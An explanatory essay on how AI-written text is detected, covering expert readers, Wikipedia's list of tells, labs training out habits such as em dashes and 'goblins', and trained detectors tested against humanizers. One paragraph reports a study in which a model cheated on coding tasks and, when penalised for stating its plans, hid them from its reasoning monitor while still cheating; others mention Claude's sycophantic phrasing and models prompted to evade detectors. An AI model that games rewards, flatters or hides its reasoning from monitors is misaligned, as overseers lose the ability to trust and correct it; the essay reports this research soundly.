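Generic writing is therefore harder to remove than a phrase, but it is also weaker evidence of who wrote the text, because a press officer with nothing to report also writes generically and a chatbot given good notes may not. Checking references still works after the method is published, since an author who knows that editors look them up can pass only by providing real ones. This protects the encyclopedia from false claims, though it no longer identifies machine text.

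### Readers who use chatbots every day

A year before Humanizer, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, tested how well people recognise machine text, including text from a model given a list of signs to avoid. They used 300 English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from eight American publications, such as *The New York Times* and *Scientific American*, and a model wrote a counterpart to each of these articles with the same title, subtitle and approximate length.

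The readers were freelancers who described themselves as native English speakers. For each article they gave a verdict, a confidence rating from 1 to 5, the passages that had influenced them and a paragraph of explanation. They received no feedback on whether their verdicts were right.

On the first 60 articles, four people who did not use chatbots for writing caught 57% of the machine-generated texts and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones. This was little better than chance, yet their average confidence was 4.03. On the same articles, five people who often used chatbots for writing or editing caught 93% and wrongly flagged 3%. Only these five, whom the paper calls experts, judged the other 240 articles.

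The table gives detection rates for the experts and three automatic detectors. Each row covers 30 machine-generated articles. "Reworded" means the text went through an extra round of paraphrasing. In the last row, the model had instructions to avoid the experts' clues.

| Machine text | Majority of five experts | Average expert | Pangram | GPTZero | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
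| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 94% | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| GPT-4o, reworded | 100% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 57% |
| o1-pro | 97% | 79% | 100% | 77% | 87% |
| o1-pro, avoiding clues | 100% | 74% | 90% | 47% | 23% |

The majority vote misclassified one of the 300 articles, a text generated by o1-pro, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. The vote flagged none of the 150 human articles, but with a sample of that size, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 2%.

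Voting helped a lot. If five readers are each right 90% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 99% of the time. These five made different mistakes because they looked for different things. One noticed names such as Emily and Sarah, at least one of which appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. Another considered whether the quotations sounded like speech, and a third whether the details served any purpose.

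Vocabulary came up in 53% of all explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, originality in 24% and quotations in 22%. But one reader who relied heavily on words common in ChatGPT's writing, and had never used Claude, caught only 80% of Claude's articles and wrongly flagged 30% of the human ones in that batch. When experts wrongly flagged a human article, vocabulary came up in 31% of their explanations, typically because the author had used a word such as "crucial".

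The guide tells Wikipedia's editors that heavy users of chatbots are right about 90% of the time, so one who tags ten pages has probably made one mistake. The 90% figure matches the average expert in the experiment, and the inference holds if about half of the pages are machine-written, as they were there. Over all five batches, the average expert caught 87% of machine-written articles and flagged 5.6% of human ones. If 50 of 1,000 pages were machine-written, such a reader would correctly tag about 43 pages and wrongly tag about 53.

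A vote by five people would avoid most of these errors, but Russell and colleagues paid each reader $2 per article, or $10 for five verdicts. At that price, checking the 65 million essays that Turnitin processed in three months of 2023 would have cost $650 million. For checking a single accusation against a student, $10 is cheap, and the readers also give reasons that the student can dispute.

### What happened when the model had the list

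For the last batch of articles, Russell and colleagues paid each expert $45 to write down the clues they looked for. They combined the answers into a guidebook with explanations and examples, much like Wikipedia's list, and told o1-pro to write articles that would get past a detector using the guidebook.

Four of the five experts caught 87% to 100% of these articles, about as many as before. The fifth caught none. This reader had taken contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and had already missed most of o1-pro's ordinary articles. The experts were less sure, though, and gave the lowest confidence rating to 15% of the articles in this batch.

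The instructions reduced some of the signs they listed. Experts mentioned vocabulary in 57% of their correct explanations for o1-pro's ordinary articles and 42% for those written with the guidebook. But avoiding one habit could lead to another. The guidebook led o1-pro to use a wider variety of names, often those of real people connected with the subject. The experts noticed that o1-pro gave these people titles such as "Dr." and "Prof." much more often than journalists do.

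Russell and colleagues also used the guidebook for detection, by having GPT-4o judge the articles with it. This comes close to directly measuring how disclosure affects a list of tells.

| GPT-4o as detector | o1-pro writing normally | o1-pro writing with the guidebook |
|---|---|---|
| Without the guidebook | 16.7% caught | 0% caught |
| With the guidebook | 86.7% caught | 3.3% caught |

GPT-4o reasoned step by step in all four cases. When it had the guidebook, it wrongly flagged 3% to 7% of human articles. With a simpler prompt, the guidebook raised its detection rate on normal articles by less, from 57% to 80%, and the rate on evasive articles was again 3.3%. So the list helped the detector only when the writer didn't have it.

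The experts who wrote the list evidently knew more than they had put into it. A person who reads chatbot prose every day can notice an unfamiliar oddity, such as the excess of professors, and give it weight immediately. Four of the five readers could still do this after the written clues were disclosed. The trouble one of them had with Claude suggests that the ability has to be kept up, and the experiment can't show how they would do against the models of late 2026. It also provides little evidence about essays by students or by people writing in a second language, because all the human articles were professionally edited American journalism.

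WHYY quotes two researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, Liam Dugan and Chris Callison-Burch, whose own work also suggests that most people are poor at spotting machine-generated text, but that some with long experience of it do fairly well. Callison-Burch adds that people think they are good at spotting it when they know the telltale signs.

### Writers who change their own prose

People with that misplaced confidence accuse real writers of using AI. Jenny Campbell, a deaf woman who told WHYY that writing had been her lifeline as a child, answered a question about mental health on Reddit in three careful paragraphs. Someone replied that AI had written it. She had to defend herself about a dozen times in five months. She has since stopped using em dashes and started putting mistakes in her comments, which she calls "painful".

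Ward, who helped to measure the rise of "delve", told the Star Tribune that she now changes the word whenever she writes it. In *Writers are now deliberately making mistakes*, Pal (October 2026) attributes the deliberate mistakes to AI detectors. These individual cases can't show how many writers have changed their style.

People began to treat dashes as a sign of machine text only recently. In an experiment that Russell and colleagues published in January 2025, experts associated machine text with an absence of dashes, and one cited dashes among the reasons for judging an article human. *Who will speak for the em dash?* (Crick, 2026) dates the first complaints on LinkedIn to late 2024. The phrase "ChatGPT hyphen" caught on in March 2025, after someone used it to complain about a fashion brand's advertising and a podcast repeated it.

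Drucker (2026), in *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?*, reports that social media users accused Nike of using AI in May 2026 because of a post about the tennis player Jannik Sinner that contained an em dash. The post also contained a sentence of the form "This isn't just X, it's Y", another well-known sign, so the dash may not have been the only reason for the accusation. Neither sign proves that Nike used a chatbot.

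Wikipedia's editors had tried to prevent this use of their list. An early version included the line "No one is taking your em-dashes away", quoted in FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025). The current guidance is to consider dashes only together with other signs. Some professional writers have refused to give up the dash. *Friends, Romans, Copy Editors — Lend Me Your Em-Dashes* (Lee, 2026) quotes with approval the journalist Bobby Ghosh, who has ignored advice against the dash for forty years and does not intend to stop.

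Ghosh has a reputation and a byline, so a suspicious reader can look at what he published before 2022, whereas Campbell's readers know only a username. The burden of avoiding suspicion therefore falls mostly on people whom nobody can vouch for, especially those who write more formally than their readers expect. They may also be wrong to avoid em dashes, since some of the newest models use fewer of them than people do.

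Deliberate mistakes may make text seem human for a while. Russell and colleagues' experts knew that people make more grammatical errors than chatbots do, while the inexperienced readers believed the opposite. But chatbots can easily add errors too. Humanizer already recommends leaving the hyphens out of common compounds, on the grounds that people hyphenate inconsistently. If enough users ask their chatbots for a few mistakes, a misspelt word will no longer reassure readers that a person wrote the text, though it will still make careful writers seem careless.

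## 2025 to 2026: laboratories train out noticed habits and new ones appear

A laboratory can change what its model writes for everyone, not only for people who use Humanizer. By autumn 2026, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic used far fewer em dashes than people do. Outsiders mostly have to guess how the companies did this, but OpenAI has published a detailed account of how it tried to remove another habit, frequent mentions of goblins.

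### Where the em dash came from

GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, hardly used em dashes. GPT-4o used about ten times as many and GPT-4.1 even more, according to Goedecke's *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?* So the cause is probably something that changed between 2022 and 2024. When OpenAI trained GPT-3.5, dashes were already common in English, and they already suited a language model because almost anything can follow them. People sometimes offer these facts as explanations, but neither would explain the increase.

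The popular theory about "delve" is that raters in Africa favoured a word from their own variety of English. That theory explains em dashes even less well. Goedecke found that em dashes made up 0.022% of the words in a collection of Nigerian English, while the general rate in recent English is 0.25% to 0.275%, according to a study of punctuation.

Goedecke thinks old books are the most likely cause of the tenfold increase in dashes. Laboratories began scanning printed books for training data (court filings show that Anthropic started in February 2024), and nineteenth-century authors used more dashes, peaking at about 0.35% around 1860. But that peak is at most 40% above the modern rate, so even a model that imitated the books of 1860 perfectly would fall far short of a tenfold increase.

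Preference training could account for the rest. Goedecke mentions an interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had added more em dashes because people liked them. A slight preference would be enough. If raters preferred the version with a dash 56% of the time, direct preference optimisation would raise its odds about tenfold, using the same setting as the earlier calculation for overused words (β = 0.1). OpenAI may have used a different method or setting, and Goedecke describes the whole discussion as largely speculation.

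### Why asking the model to stop often failed

Users who disliked the dashes told ChatGPT to leave them out, and many complained on OpenAI's forum that it kept using them. Part of the reason may be that a model chooses each token separately, so the instruction has to work at every point where a dash would fit.

If a model uses a dash at one in ten of the places where a dash could go, an article with 50 such places will contain about five dashes. If an instruction to avoid dashes lowers the rate to one in a hundred, 90% of the dashes disappear, but about 40% of articles still contain at least one. A user who asked for none will feel that the model ignored the request.

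In November 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would obey an instruction to avoid em dashes. This did not change what it wrote for users who did not give the instruction, so an em dash remained a usable sign of ChatGPT text from those users.

In *Your dashes suggest which model you're copy-pasting from*, Keleher gave 17 models the same five writing tasks, such as a LinkedIn post about a career lesson, without mentioning dashes. GPT-5 used them about a quarter less than GPT-4.1, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released after Altman's announcement, used them about 60% less. The test was small, with only 26 dashes from GPT-5.5, and Keleher chose tasks that were likely to produce dashes. But the results suggest that default dash use was falling gradually in early 2026 and was still well above zero. In June, Drucker still described the em dash as a common connector in text from ChatGPT and Claude.

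Keleher also noticed that models space their dashes differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 put a space on each side of all 62 of its em dashes, whereas GPT-4.1 left the spaces out around 52 of its 58. Keleher had switched to the shorter en dash to look less like a chatbot, but came to think this was useless because a reader who notices the length of a dash will probably also look at the content.

### Rules in Claude's system prompt

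A chatbot company usually gives its model a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that come before the user's first message. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, including old versions, so anyone can see which habits it has tried to suppress in this way.

In September, Willison (2026) reported in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 tells Claude to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" because such words "come off as disingenuous". This is a documented case of a laboratory acting against a habit that users had complained about. It also shows that training had not removed the habit by the time Anthropic released the model, since the rule would otherwise have been unnecessary.

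Willison had already quoted the same ban when comparing the prompts for the earlier models Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, followed several such rules through four versions of Opus and found that they appeared and disappeared. He believes that Anthropic first forbids a habit in the prompt, then trains the next model to avoid it and deletes the rule. Sometimes the habit returns in a later model, as he thinks happened with "honestly" and "straightforward", and Anthropic has to add the rule back.

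That is a reasonable guess, but the prompts contain only the rules, not the reasons for changing them. Anthropic could also have deleted a rule because it had side effects or because a shorter prompt worked better.

Chatbots were notorious for bulleted lists and bold text, and Fable 5's prompt told Claude to write explanations and reports as prose without them. Breunig partly blames this rule for the "short, curt points compressed into dense paragraphs" that Fable 5 and Opus 5 wrote. The models still produced lists, but without the bullets that had made them easy to read.

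Fable 5.1's prompt relaxed the rule, but Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, covers prose that "runs long and dense" and chat replies with less structure than their content needs. Anthropic had worked to reduce formatting and was now advising customers on how to restore some of it.

### Phrases that outlast the complaints

Programmers who use Claude Code see a lot of Claude's writing, and they complain about it in dated public bug reports. *Claudialect* (Jadhav, 2026) used these reports to trace two phrases.

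In July 2025, Claude Code asked a user whether it should delete some code. The user typed "Yes please", and Claude answered "You're absolutely right!", although the user had made no claim. A bug report about the exchange spread, and by early September a website was counting how often Claude used the phrase each day. On 29 September, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and said it had trained the model to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. By the new year, users were complaining about other words.

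Anthropic stated the general aim in its announcement, but it is still an inference that this training removed the phrase, and Jadhav doesn't claim to have proved it.

The second phrase was "load-bearing", which Claude applied to functions, paragraphs and many other things. One user counted 0.5 uses per 10,000 words in Opus 4.6 and 12 in Opus 4.7. A user reported the problem on 26 April 2026, and a discussion of how to stop it drew 229 comments. People still found the word in Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, even after adding rules against it to Claude Code's instruction file. One person's count is weak support for a 24-fold increase, though Jadhav thinks the many complaints leave no doubt that use jumped.

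The two cases suggest that tells fade at very different speeds. "You're absolutely right!" faded within about six months of the first report, while "load-bearing" survived at least two new releases. "Load-bearing" spread with a model that came out after Anthropic had started training against verbal flattery, so a release can bring a new tell while an old one fades.

### How goblins got into ChatGPT

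OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced a verbal habit in its models to its source and tried to remove it. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar, so the company looked for verbal tics that might be responsible. A safety researcher who had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in the model's metaphors asked colleagues to check those words as well. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

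The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that the mentions of goblins were concentrated in responses using "Nerdy", one of several personalities ChatGPT then offered. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, which made goblins about 78 times as common per response with that setting as without it.

The instructions behind the setting called for playful language, which explains some of the difference. The rest came from training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same task many times, a reward signal scores each attempt, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. One reward was meant to encourage the Nerdy style. OpenAI used Codex, its programming assistant, to compare answers to the same tasks with and without mentions of goblins or gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward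 unintentionally gave higher scores to the answers that mentioned them.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without them, though the rate without them was much lower. OpenAI concluded that the style had probably transferred from Nerdy answers to ordinary ones.

Model-written training data then amplified the habit. Developers often reuse answers from one round of training as examples for *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. Some of the rewarded answers mentioned goblins, so a model that learned from them mentioned goblins more often, and its answers could end up in the next set of examples. If each round raised the rate of goblin mentions by half, four rounds would multiply it by about five. When OpenAI searched the examples for GPT-5.5, it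 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further investigation showed that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also overused, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

This loop has the opposite effect to edited web pages, which would gradually remove a tell from training data. Its effect may also be stronger, because developers select these examples to teach the model how to answer, whereas a web page is one of billions.

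In March 2026, OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, removed the reward that favoured the creatures, and filtered training data that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause. Goblins appeared in its output even more often than in GPT-5.4's, although it never came with a Nerdy setting. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction suppressing goblins to Codex's prompt and published a command for users who wanted to restore them.

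About four months therefore passed between the first count and the withdrawal of the personality, and one more model with the habit reached users. That is slow compared with an author, who can delete "delve" in a minute. OpenAI also had unusual advantages, because it could inspect its own rewards and training data and was looking for a handful of words that hardly anyone needs. A common phrase such as "rather than" would be harder to remove, since filtering out every example that contains it would discard a lot of good writing.

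Penalising a sign can also remove it without changing the behaviour that produced it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote out its plan to do so in its reasoning, the notes it makes before it answers. When they penalised the model for writing such plans, it learned to leave them out but still often cheated. They advise developers against putting strong pressure on what a model writes in its reasoning. Training away em dashes doesn't hide any underlying behaviour, but training away flattering phrases might, because a model that has stopped writing "You're absolutely right!" may still agree with a bad suggestion in plainer words.

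### 100,000 articles on the same topics

In September 2026, Druck and two colleagues at the firm Graphite published a comparison that covered many habits at once. They collected 10,000 human articles written before ChatGPT's release and had nine models write about the same topics, for a total of 90,000 machine articles. They counted a word, short phrase or pattern as a tell if a model used it at least twice as often as people did and it was common enough to measure. Patterns could contain gaps, as in "less like a … and more like", which Claude Opus 5 used about 105 times as often as people did.

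Graphite is a digital marketing agency, so it has a commercial interest in how readers perceive machine-written articles. It has released the articles and the list of tells, so anyone can repeat the counts.

In its articles, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used em dashes 88% less often than the human writers did, and a group of well-known tells, including "delve" and "landscape", 29% less often. But it used corrective phrases such as "rather than" and "not just" 12 times as often as the human writers, and it had about 3,700 tells in total, slightly more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

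Many of Astra's tells were new. Only 45% of the tells found in either model appeared in both. If each model had about 3,700, they shared roughly 2,300, so about 1,400 of Sol's tells had disappeared and Astra had about as many new ones. Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol. The cut-off exaggerates the turnover a little, because a word that goes from 1.9 to 2.1 times the human rate counts as a new tell, although no reader would notice the difference.

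Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, six days after the study appeared, and Druck and his colleagues ran the same test on it. Franzen (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* that em dashes fell from 2.92 per 1,000 words in Opus 5 to 0.015. That is about one in 67,000 words, but the number of tells fell by only 4%.

| Model | Difference from human word use | Number of tells |
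|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.064 | 2,666 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.052 | 2,548 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.101 | slightly under 3,700 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.109 | about 3,700 |

The middle column measures how much a model's overall word use differs from the human writers', where 0 means identical use. By this measure, Claude became more like the human writers and GPT became less like them, even though both had almost stopped using em dashes. Claude's improvement is larger over a longer period, with about a third fewer tells in Opus 5.5 than the 3,746 in Opus 4.

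Graphite used Claude Opus 5 to score 1,000 articles from each source for "mannered prose", meaning metaphor and flourish where a direct statement would do. Human articles averaged 6.65 out of 100, Astra 7.91 and Opus 5.5 10.57, down from 16.75 for Opus 5. By this measure, Astra's articles are nearly as plain as people's, although their vocabulary is further from human vocabulary than Claude's is. The scores reflect one model's judgement of style, and that model was in effect judging some of its own writing.

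In Opus 5.5, too, new favourite phrases replaced some of the old ones. It used "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5 and "this matters" 116 times as often as people. Opus 5 had used "is genuinely" 26 times as often as Opus 5.5 did. Graphite gave every model the same prompt, which did not mention known tells, so "is genuinely" probably declined because the model itself changed. The decline fits Breunig's theory that Anthropic trains away habits it first forbade in a prompt.

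### Habits that belong to one company

Graphite found nearly 13,000 tells, and 65% of them occurred in only one company's models. GPT-6 Astra tended to use corrections, Claude Opus 5 superlatives such as "single most", and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro formal transitions such as "furthermore". The linguist Karolina Rudnicka found a similar difference on a smaller scale, according to the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*. In texts about diabetes, ChatGPT tended to write "glucose" and Gemini "blood sugar", and the two differed about as clearly as two human authors.

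A list of tells from one model may therefore be of little use on another. In Russell and colleagues' experiment, one reader knew ChatGPT's vocabulary but had never used Claude, and that knowledge was little help in spotting Claude's text.

Models can also pick up habits from other companies' models. In August, the blogger cmart (2026) complained in *Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?* that short, punchy sentences had spread from Claude to models such as Kimi K3, which the blogger believed had been trained partly on Claude's answers. This is one reader's impression, but the goblins spread from one OpenAI model to the next through model-written examples, and there is no obvious reason the same could not happen between companies. A habit that Anthropic has removed from Claude could then persist in models that learned from an older version.

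### Did publicity cause the falls?

Druck suspects that laboratories test for particular tells and try to remove them. "My guess is they have sort of targeted evals", he told Franzen. His data seem at first to support this. The 11 well-known tells weakened in all three companies' models, but Astra had as many tells in total as its predecessor because lesser-known ones replaced them.

The comparison is not quite fair, however. People noticed "delve" and the em dash because older models overused them so heavily. Any group of words chosen for being extreme in one model will probably look less extreme in the next, just as the tallest children in a class tend to have siblings closer to average height. About 1,400 of Sol's tells failed to qualify in Astra, and hardly any of those can have been famous, so tells evidently come and go without publicity.

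A better test would pair each famous tell with an obscure one that was equally common and that the same old model overused to the same degree. If the famous tells fell by 40% in later models and the obscure ones by 35%, attention would explain very little of the decline. If the obscure ones fell by only 5%, attention would be the likely cause. Someone could run this test on the articles Graphite released.

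Even then, it would be unclear how the tell was trained out. The laboratory might have penalised it on purpose. Raters might have marked it down because they had read about it, as some of Juzek and Ward's participants seem to have done with "nuanced". Or the laboratory might have reacted to customer complaints, as OpenAI did with goblins before any list of tells mentioned the word.

Companies probably made some deliberate effort to reduce em dashes. Astra used them 95% less often than GPT-5 and 88% less often than people, so GPT-5 must have used them about 2.4 times as often as people. A drop that large, after years of public mockery, is hard to attribute to chance. Chance is even less likely because two companies made the same change.

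### Going past the human rate

Opus 5 already used em dashes about as often as the human writers did. Opus 5.5 uses almost none, which makes it less like the human writers in this respect. Franzen reports that the combined strength of the 11 well-known tells fell by only 6% between the two models, which makes sense if em dashes had already stopped distinguishing Claude's articles from human ones.

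A reward that takes off a point for every dash could produce this result, because a model would score highest by using none. To reward the human rate instead, a laboratory would have to compare many answers at once, because a single article with no dashes is normal. Neither Franzen nor Druck knows which method the companies used, but the near-zero rate is what a penalty for every dash would produce.

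The em dash has consequently gone from being evidence of machine writing to being evidence of human writing. Suppose 60% of human articles of 1,000 words contain at least one em dash, compared with about 1.5% of Opus 5.5's. In a collection drawn equally from people and Opus 5.5, an article with a dash has only about a 2% chance of being from Opus 5.5, while one without a dash has about a 71% chance. An editor who rejected every article with a dash would therefore reject almost entirely human work.

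An editor who rejected every article without a dash would do better, but would still wrongly reject 40% of the human articles. The advantage would also be short-lived, because any user can ask for dashes and a laboratory can restore them in its next model. Many people also still use older models that add plenty of dashes. The dash is still seen as a sign of machine-generated text, so some writers avoid it to seem human, although the newest chatbots avoid it too.

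Matching the average human rate of corrective phrasing would not solve the problem either. In classical rhetoric, *epanorthosis* is a figure in which a speaker makes a statement and then corrects it with something stronger. Dolan (2026), in *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history*, gives the example "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." He reports on a preprint that found early signs that models overuse the figure in some genres and underuse it in others. If people use it in 10% of speeches and 2% of technical reports, a model that uses it in 6% of both matches the human average (given equal numbers of each) but uses it too rarely in speeches and too often in reports.

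### Grammar is harder to train away

Reinhart and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon found the same failure to adapt when they compared human texts with machine continuations. People write differently in a television script and an academic article, while models kept much of their own style in both. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Is It Human, or Is It AI?*, the models used present participle clauses two to five times as often as people, as in GPT-4o's "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring". They also used 1.5 to 2 times as many nominalisations (nouns made from other words, such as "evaluation" from "evaluate").

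These ratios are much lower than those for vocabulary, but a common feature can be better evidence than a rare one. Versions of ChatGPT used "tapestry" and "camaraderie" about 150 times as often as people do. If people use "tapestry" once in a million words and a chatbot uses it 150 times, a 1,000-word text from the chatbot has only about a 14% chance of containing it. If people use an average of five participle clauses in 1,000 words and a chatbot uses 15, a rule that flags 1,000-word texts with ten or more will flag about 93% of the chatbot's texts and 3% of the human ones.

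Those rates are invented, and the calculation treats all human writers alike. A novelist who often uses participles would be flagged repeatedly, much as the non-native writers were in Liang and colleagues' study. So a grammatical count works best when a teacher or editor can compare the text with others by the same person.

Users will find grammatical habits such as frequent participle clauses hard to remove. They can search a draft for "tapestry", but few could find every participle clause, and deleting one usually means rewriting the sentence. Banning these clauses in the prompt would also produce strange prose, since people use them too. The differences from human writing were largest in models that developers had tuned to follow instructions, so developers are in a better position to reduce them.

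It is unclear whether they have done so. Reinhart's team tested GPT-4o and Llama models, which are now old, and Graphite's count covered words and short patterns but not grammar. A laboratory could in principle reward a model for using participles and nominalisations as often as people do. It would first have to decide whose writing to match, because rates that suit a journal article would sound wrong in a television script.

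## 2025 to 2026: trained detectors and the systems tuned against them

A count of participle clauses is weak evidence alone, but a program can combine it with many other small differences. Commercial detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero do this without a handwritten list of signs. Each uses a *trained classifier*, a neural network that developers train on large numbers of human and machine texts until it gives the machine texts higher scores.

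Small differences add up across features just as they do across sentences. Suppose each of 1,000 independent features appears in 60% of machine texts and 50% of human ones. A machine text will contain about 600 of them and a human text about 500, give or take about 16. If someone identifies 50 of the features and removes them all, the machine text still has about 570, more than almost any human text. Real features overlap, and a network doesn't contain a list of them that someone could publish, but deleting "delve" does little against such a detector for much the same reason.

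### Training on matched pairs

OpenAI's detectors of 2019 and 2023 were trained classifiers too, and both missed most chatbot text. In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) credit Pangram's better results mainly to its training examples and method.

For each human text in the training set, a language model writes a counterpart on the same topic and of about the same length. A four-star restaurant review, for example, gets a machine-written four-star review of the same restaurant. Without this matching, the detector might learn which subjects chatbots write about most instead of how they write. Emi and Spero also remove obvious giveaways, such as an opening line that announces the essay, because a classifier that could rely on them would learn little else.

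Accuracy levelled off at about 98% as the company added more random training examples, because most were too easy to classify. So it ran a partly trained detector on millions of human documents from 2021 or earlier and picked out ones the detector wrongly flagged as machine-written. It then had language models write counterparts to these documents and trained the detector again on both, so that it could learn the boundary between human and machine text from difficult examples. The detector's false-positive rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02% overall, and from 5.34% to 0.05% on Wikipedia articles.

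Measuring a rate this low requires a very large sample. At 0.02%, a test on 1,000 human texts would usually find no errors, so Emi and Spero kept about 4 million documents out of training to measure the rate.

They also tested Pangram on the 91 TOEFL essays on which Liang and colleagues had found such high error rates, and it flagged none. It flagged 0.09% of 5,600 essays by Asian undergraduates learning English. These are the company's own figures, but a lower error rate is plausible because Pangram's training pool contained 165,000 texts by people writing in a second language.

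A trained classifier can still rely too heavily on the habits of particular models. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), by entrants in a detection contest, describes features based on such habits that worked well in training but never appeared in a new kind of text. Broader measures, such as variety of vocabulary and how far a compression program can shrink the text, kept working. The team's next detector used 44 broad measures and none tied to a specific generator.

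### What the companies publish

Pangram describes its training methods in technical reports and, since early 2026, has issued a model card with each new version. *Introducing Pangram 3.2* (Thai, 2026) compares the model card to a nutrition label. One of these cards, *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), gives false-positive rates of 0.02% for academic writing in English and 0.49% for poetry. It warns that lists, manuals, templated writing and dense equations are more likely to cause false positives. GPTZero at first measured how predictable a text was, then switched to a trained classifier in autumn 2023. It published a technical paper in February 2026.

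A customer of either service submits a text and gets back a score, but can't see the network or the texts it was trained on. So only the general method is public, much as Boháček and Farid described their detector for fake videos but withheld the trained version. This makes the companies' accuracy figures hard to check. The figures often come from private data and a single threshold, as two economists at the University of Chicago complained before running their own test.

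### An independent audit in 2025

For *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, novels, résumés, and product and restaurant reviews. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, each wrote a counterpart to every passage. Jabarian and Imas then ran three commercial detectors and a free one trained on GPT-2 text.

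The table shows the error rates when a detector flags every passage that scores at least 0.5 out of 1. The last column gives the range across the four models.

| Detector | Human passages flagged | Machine passages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37.3% |
| Free detector | 95.0% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

The free detector missed few machine passages only because it flagged nearly everything. Originality.ai's worst figure is mostly due to the 0.5 threshold. When Jabarian and Imas picked the best threshold for each detector and genre, Originality.ai missed less than 5% of every kind of machine passage. But they picked those thresholds on the same passages they tested, which makes all the detectors' results look better. Pangram flagged no human passage at 0.5, but with a sample of this size, its true false-positive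 rate could still be about 0.15%.

The researchers then ran the machine-written passages through StealthGPT, a commercial humanizer. On product reviews from GPT-4.1, with the tuned thresholds, GPTZero's miss rate rose from 0.5% to 68%, Originality.ai's from 0.8% to 9%, and Pangram's from zero to 2.5%. GPTZero missed around half or more of the humanized passages in most genres. Detectors that perform similarly on ordinary chatbot text can therefore differ greatly on text altered to evade them.

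Jabarian and Imas advise institutions to decide first how many false positives they can accept, then compare how much machine text each detector misses within that limit. With a limit of 0.5%, only Pangram's detection rate did not fall. They do not expect the ranking to last, and call for regular published audits like the stress tests regulators require of banks.

### Imitations of 99 authors

The research group Epoch AI tested newer versions of the three commercial detectors in June 2026. It used 495 human passages of about 500 words, five each from 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all published before 2022. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each read each author's five passages and wrote a new piece in the same style. Each model also wrote a piece on the same topic from a short, plain request, with no author to imitate. This produced 297 imitations and 297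 plain pieces.

| Passages | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Plain request, missed | 0% | 1% | under 1% |
| All imitations, missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Imitated fiction, missed | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Imitated blogs, missed | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Imitated science, missed | 25% | 24% | 29% |

The detectors caught almost all the texts produced by a plain request, but missed between a tenth and a fifth after a single change to the request. Science was the hardest genre for all three detectors, perhaps because its conventions leave an author fewer choices. Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations. Of the 19 human passages that Originality.ai flagged, 16 were fiction.

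Pangram and GPTZero sometimes return a verdict of "Mixed", meaning part human and part machine. Epoch AI counted this as a miss because no passage was mixed. A cautious reader would probably look again at such a text. If "Mixed" counts as a detection, the miss rates for imitations fall to 6.1% for Pangram and 8.8% for GPTZero.

The samples are small once divided by genre and model. The human passages also come in groups of five by the same author, so they are weaker evidence about false positives than 495 passages by separate authors would be. Even if the passages were independent, finding no errors would be compatible with an actual false-positive rate of about 0.6%. Results for professional authors are a poor guide to results for students. Epoch AI tried only one way of avoiding detection, and none of the models had been trained to use it.

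### When a detector becomes the target

Nicks and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model can learn to evade a detector if training rewards it for low scores. A company like Pangram needs to know whether a model trained against one detector also gets past others. Two linked competitions test this every year. Teams in the PAN contest build detectors, and teams in the ELOQUENT contest submit machine text meant to fool them. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) calls this arrangement "builder–breaker".

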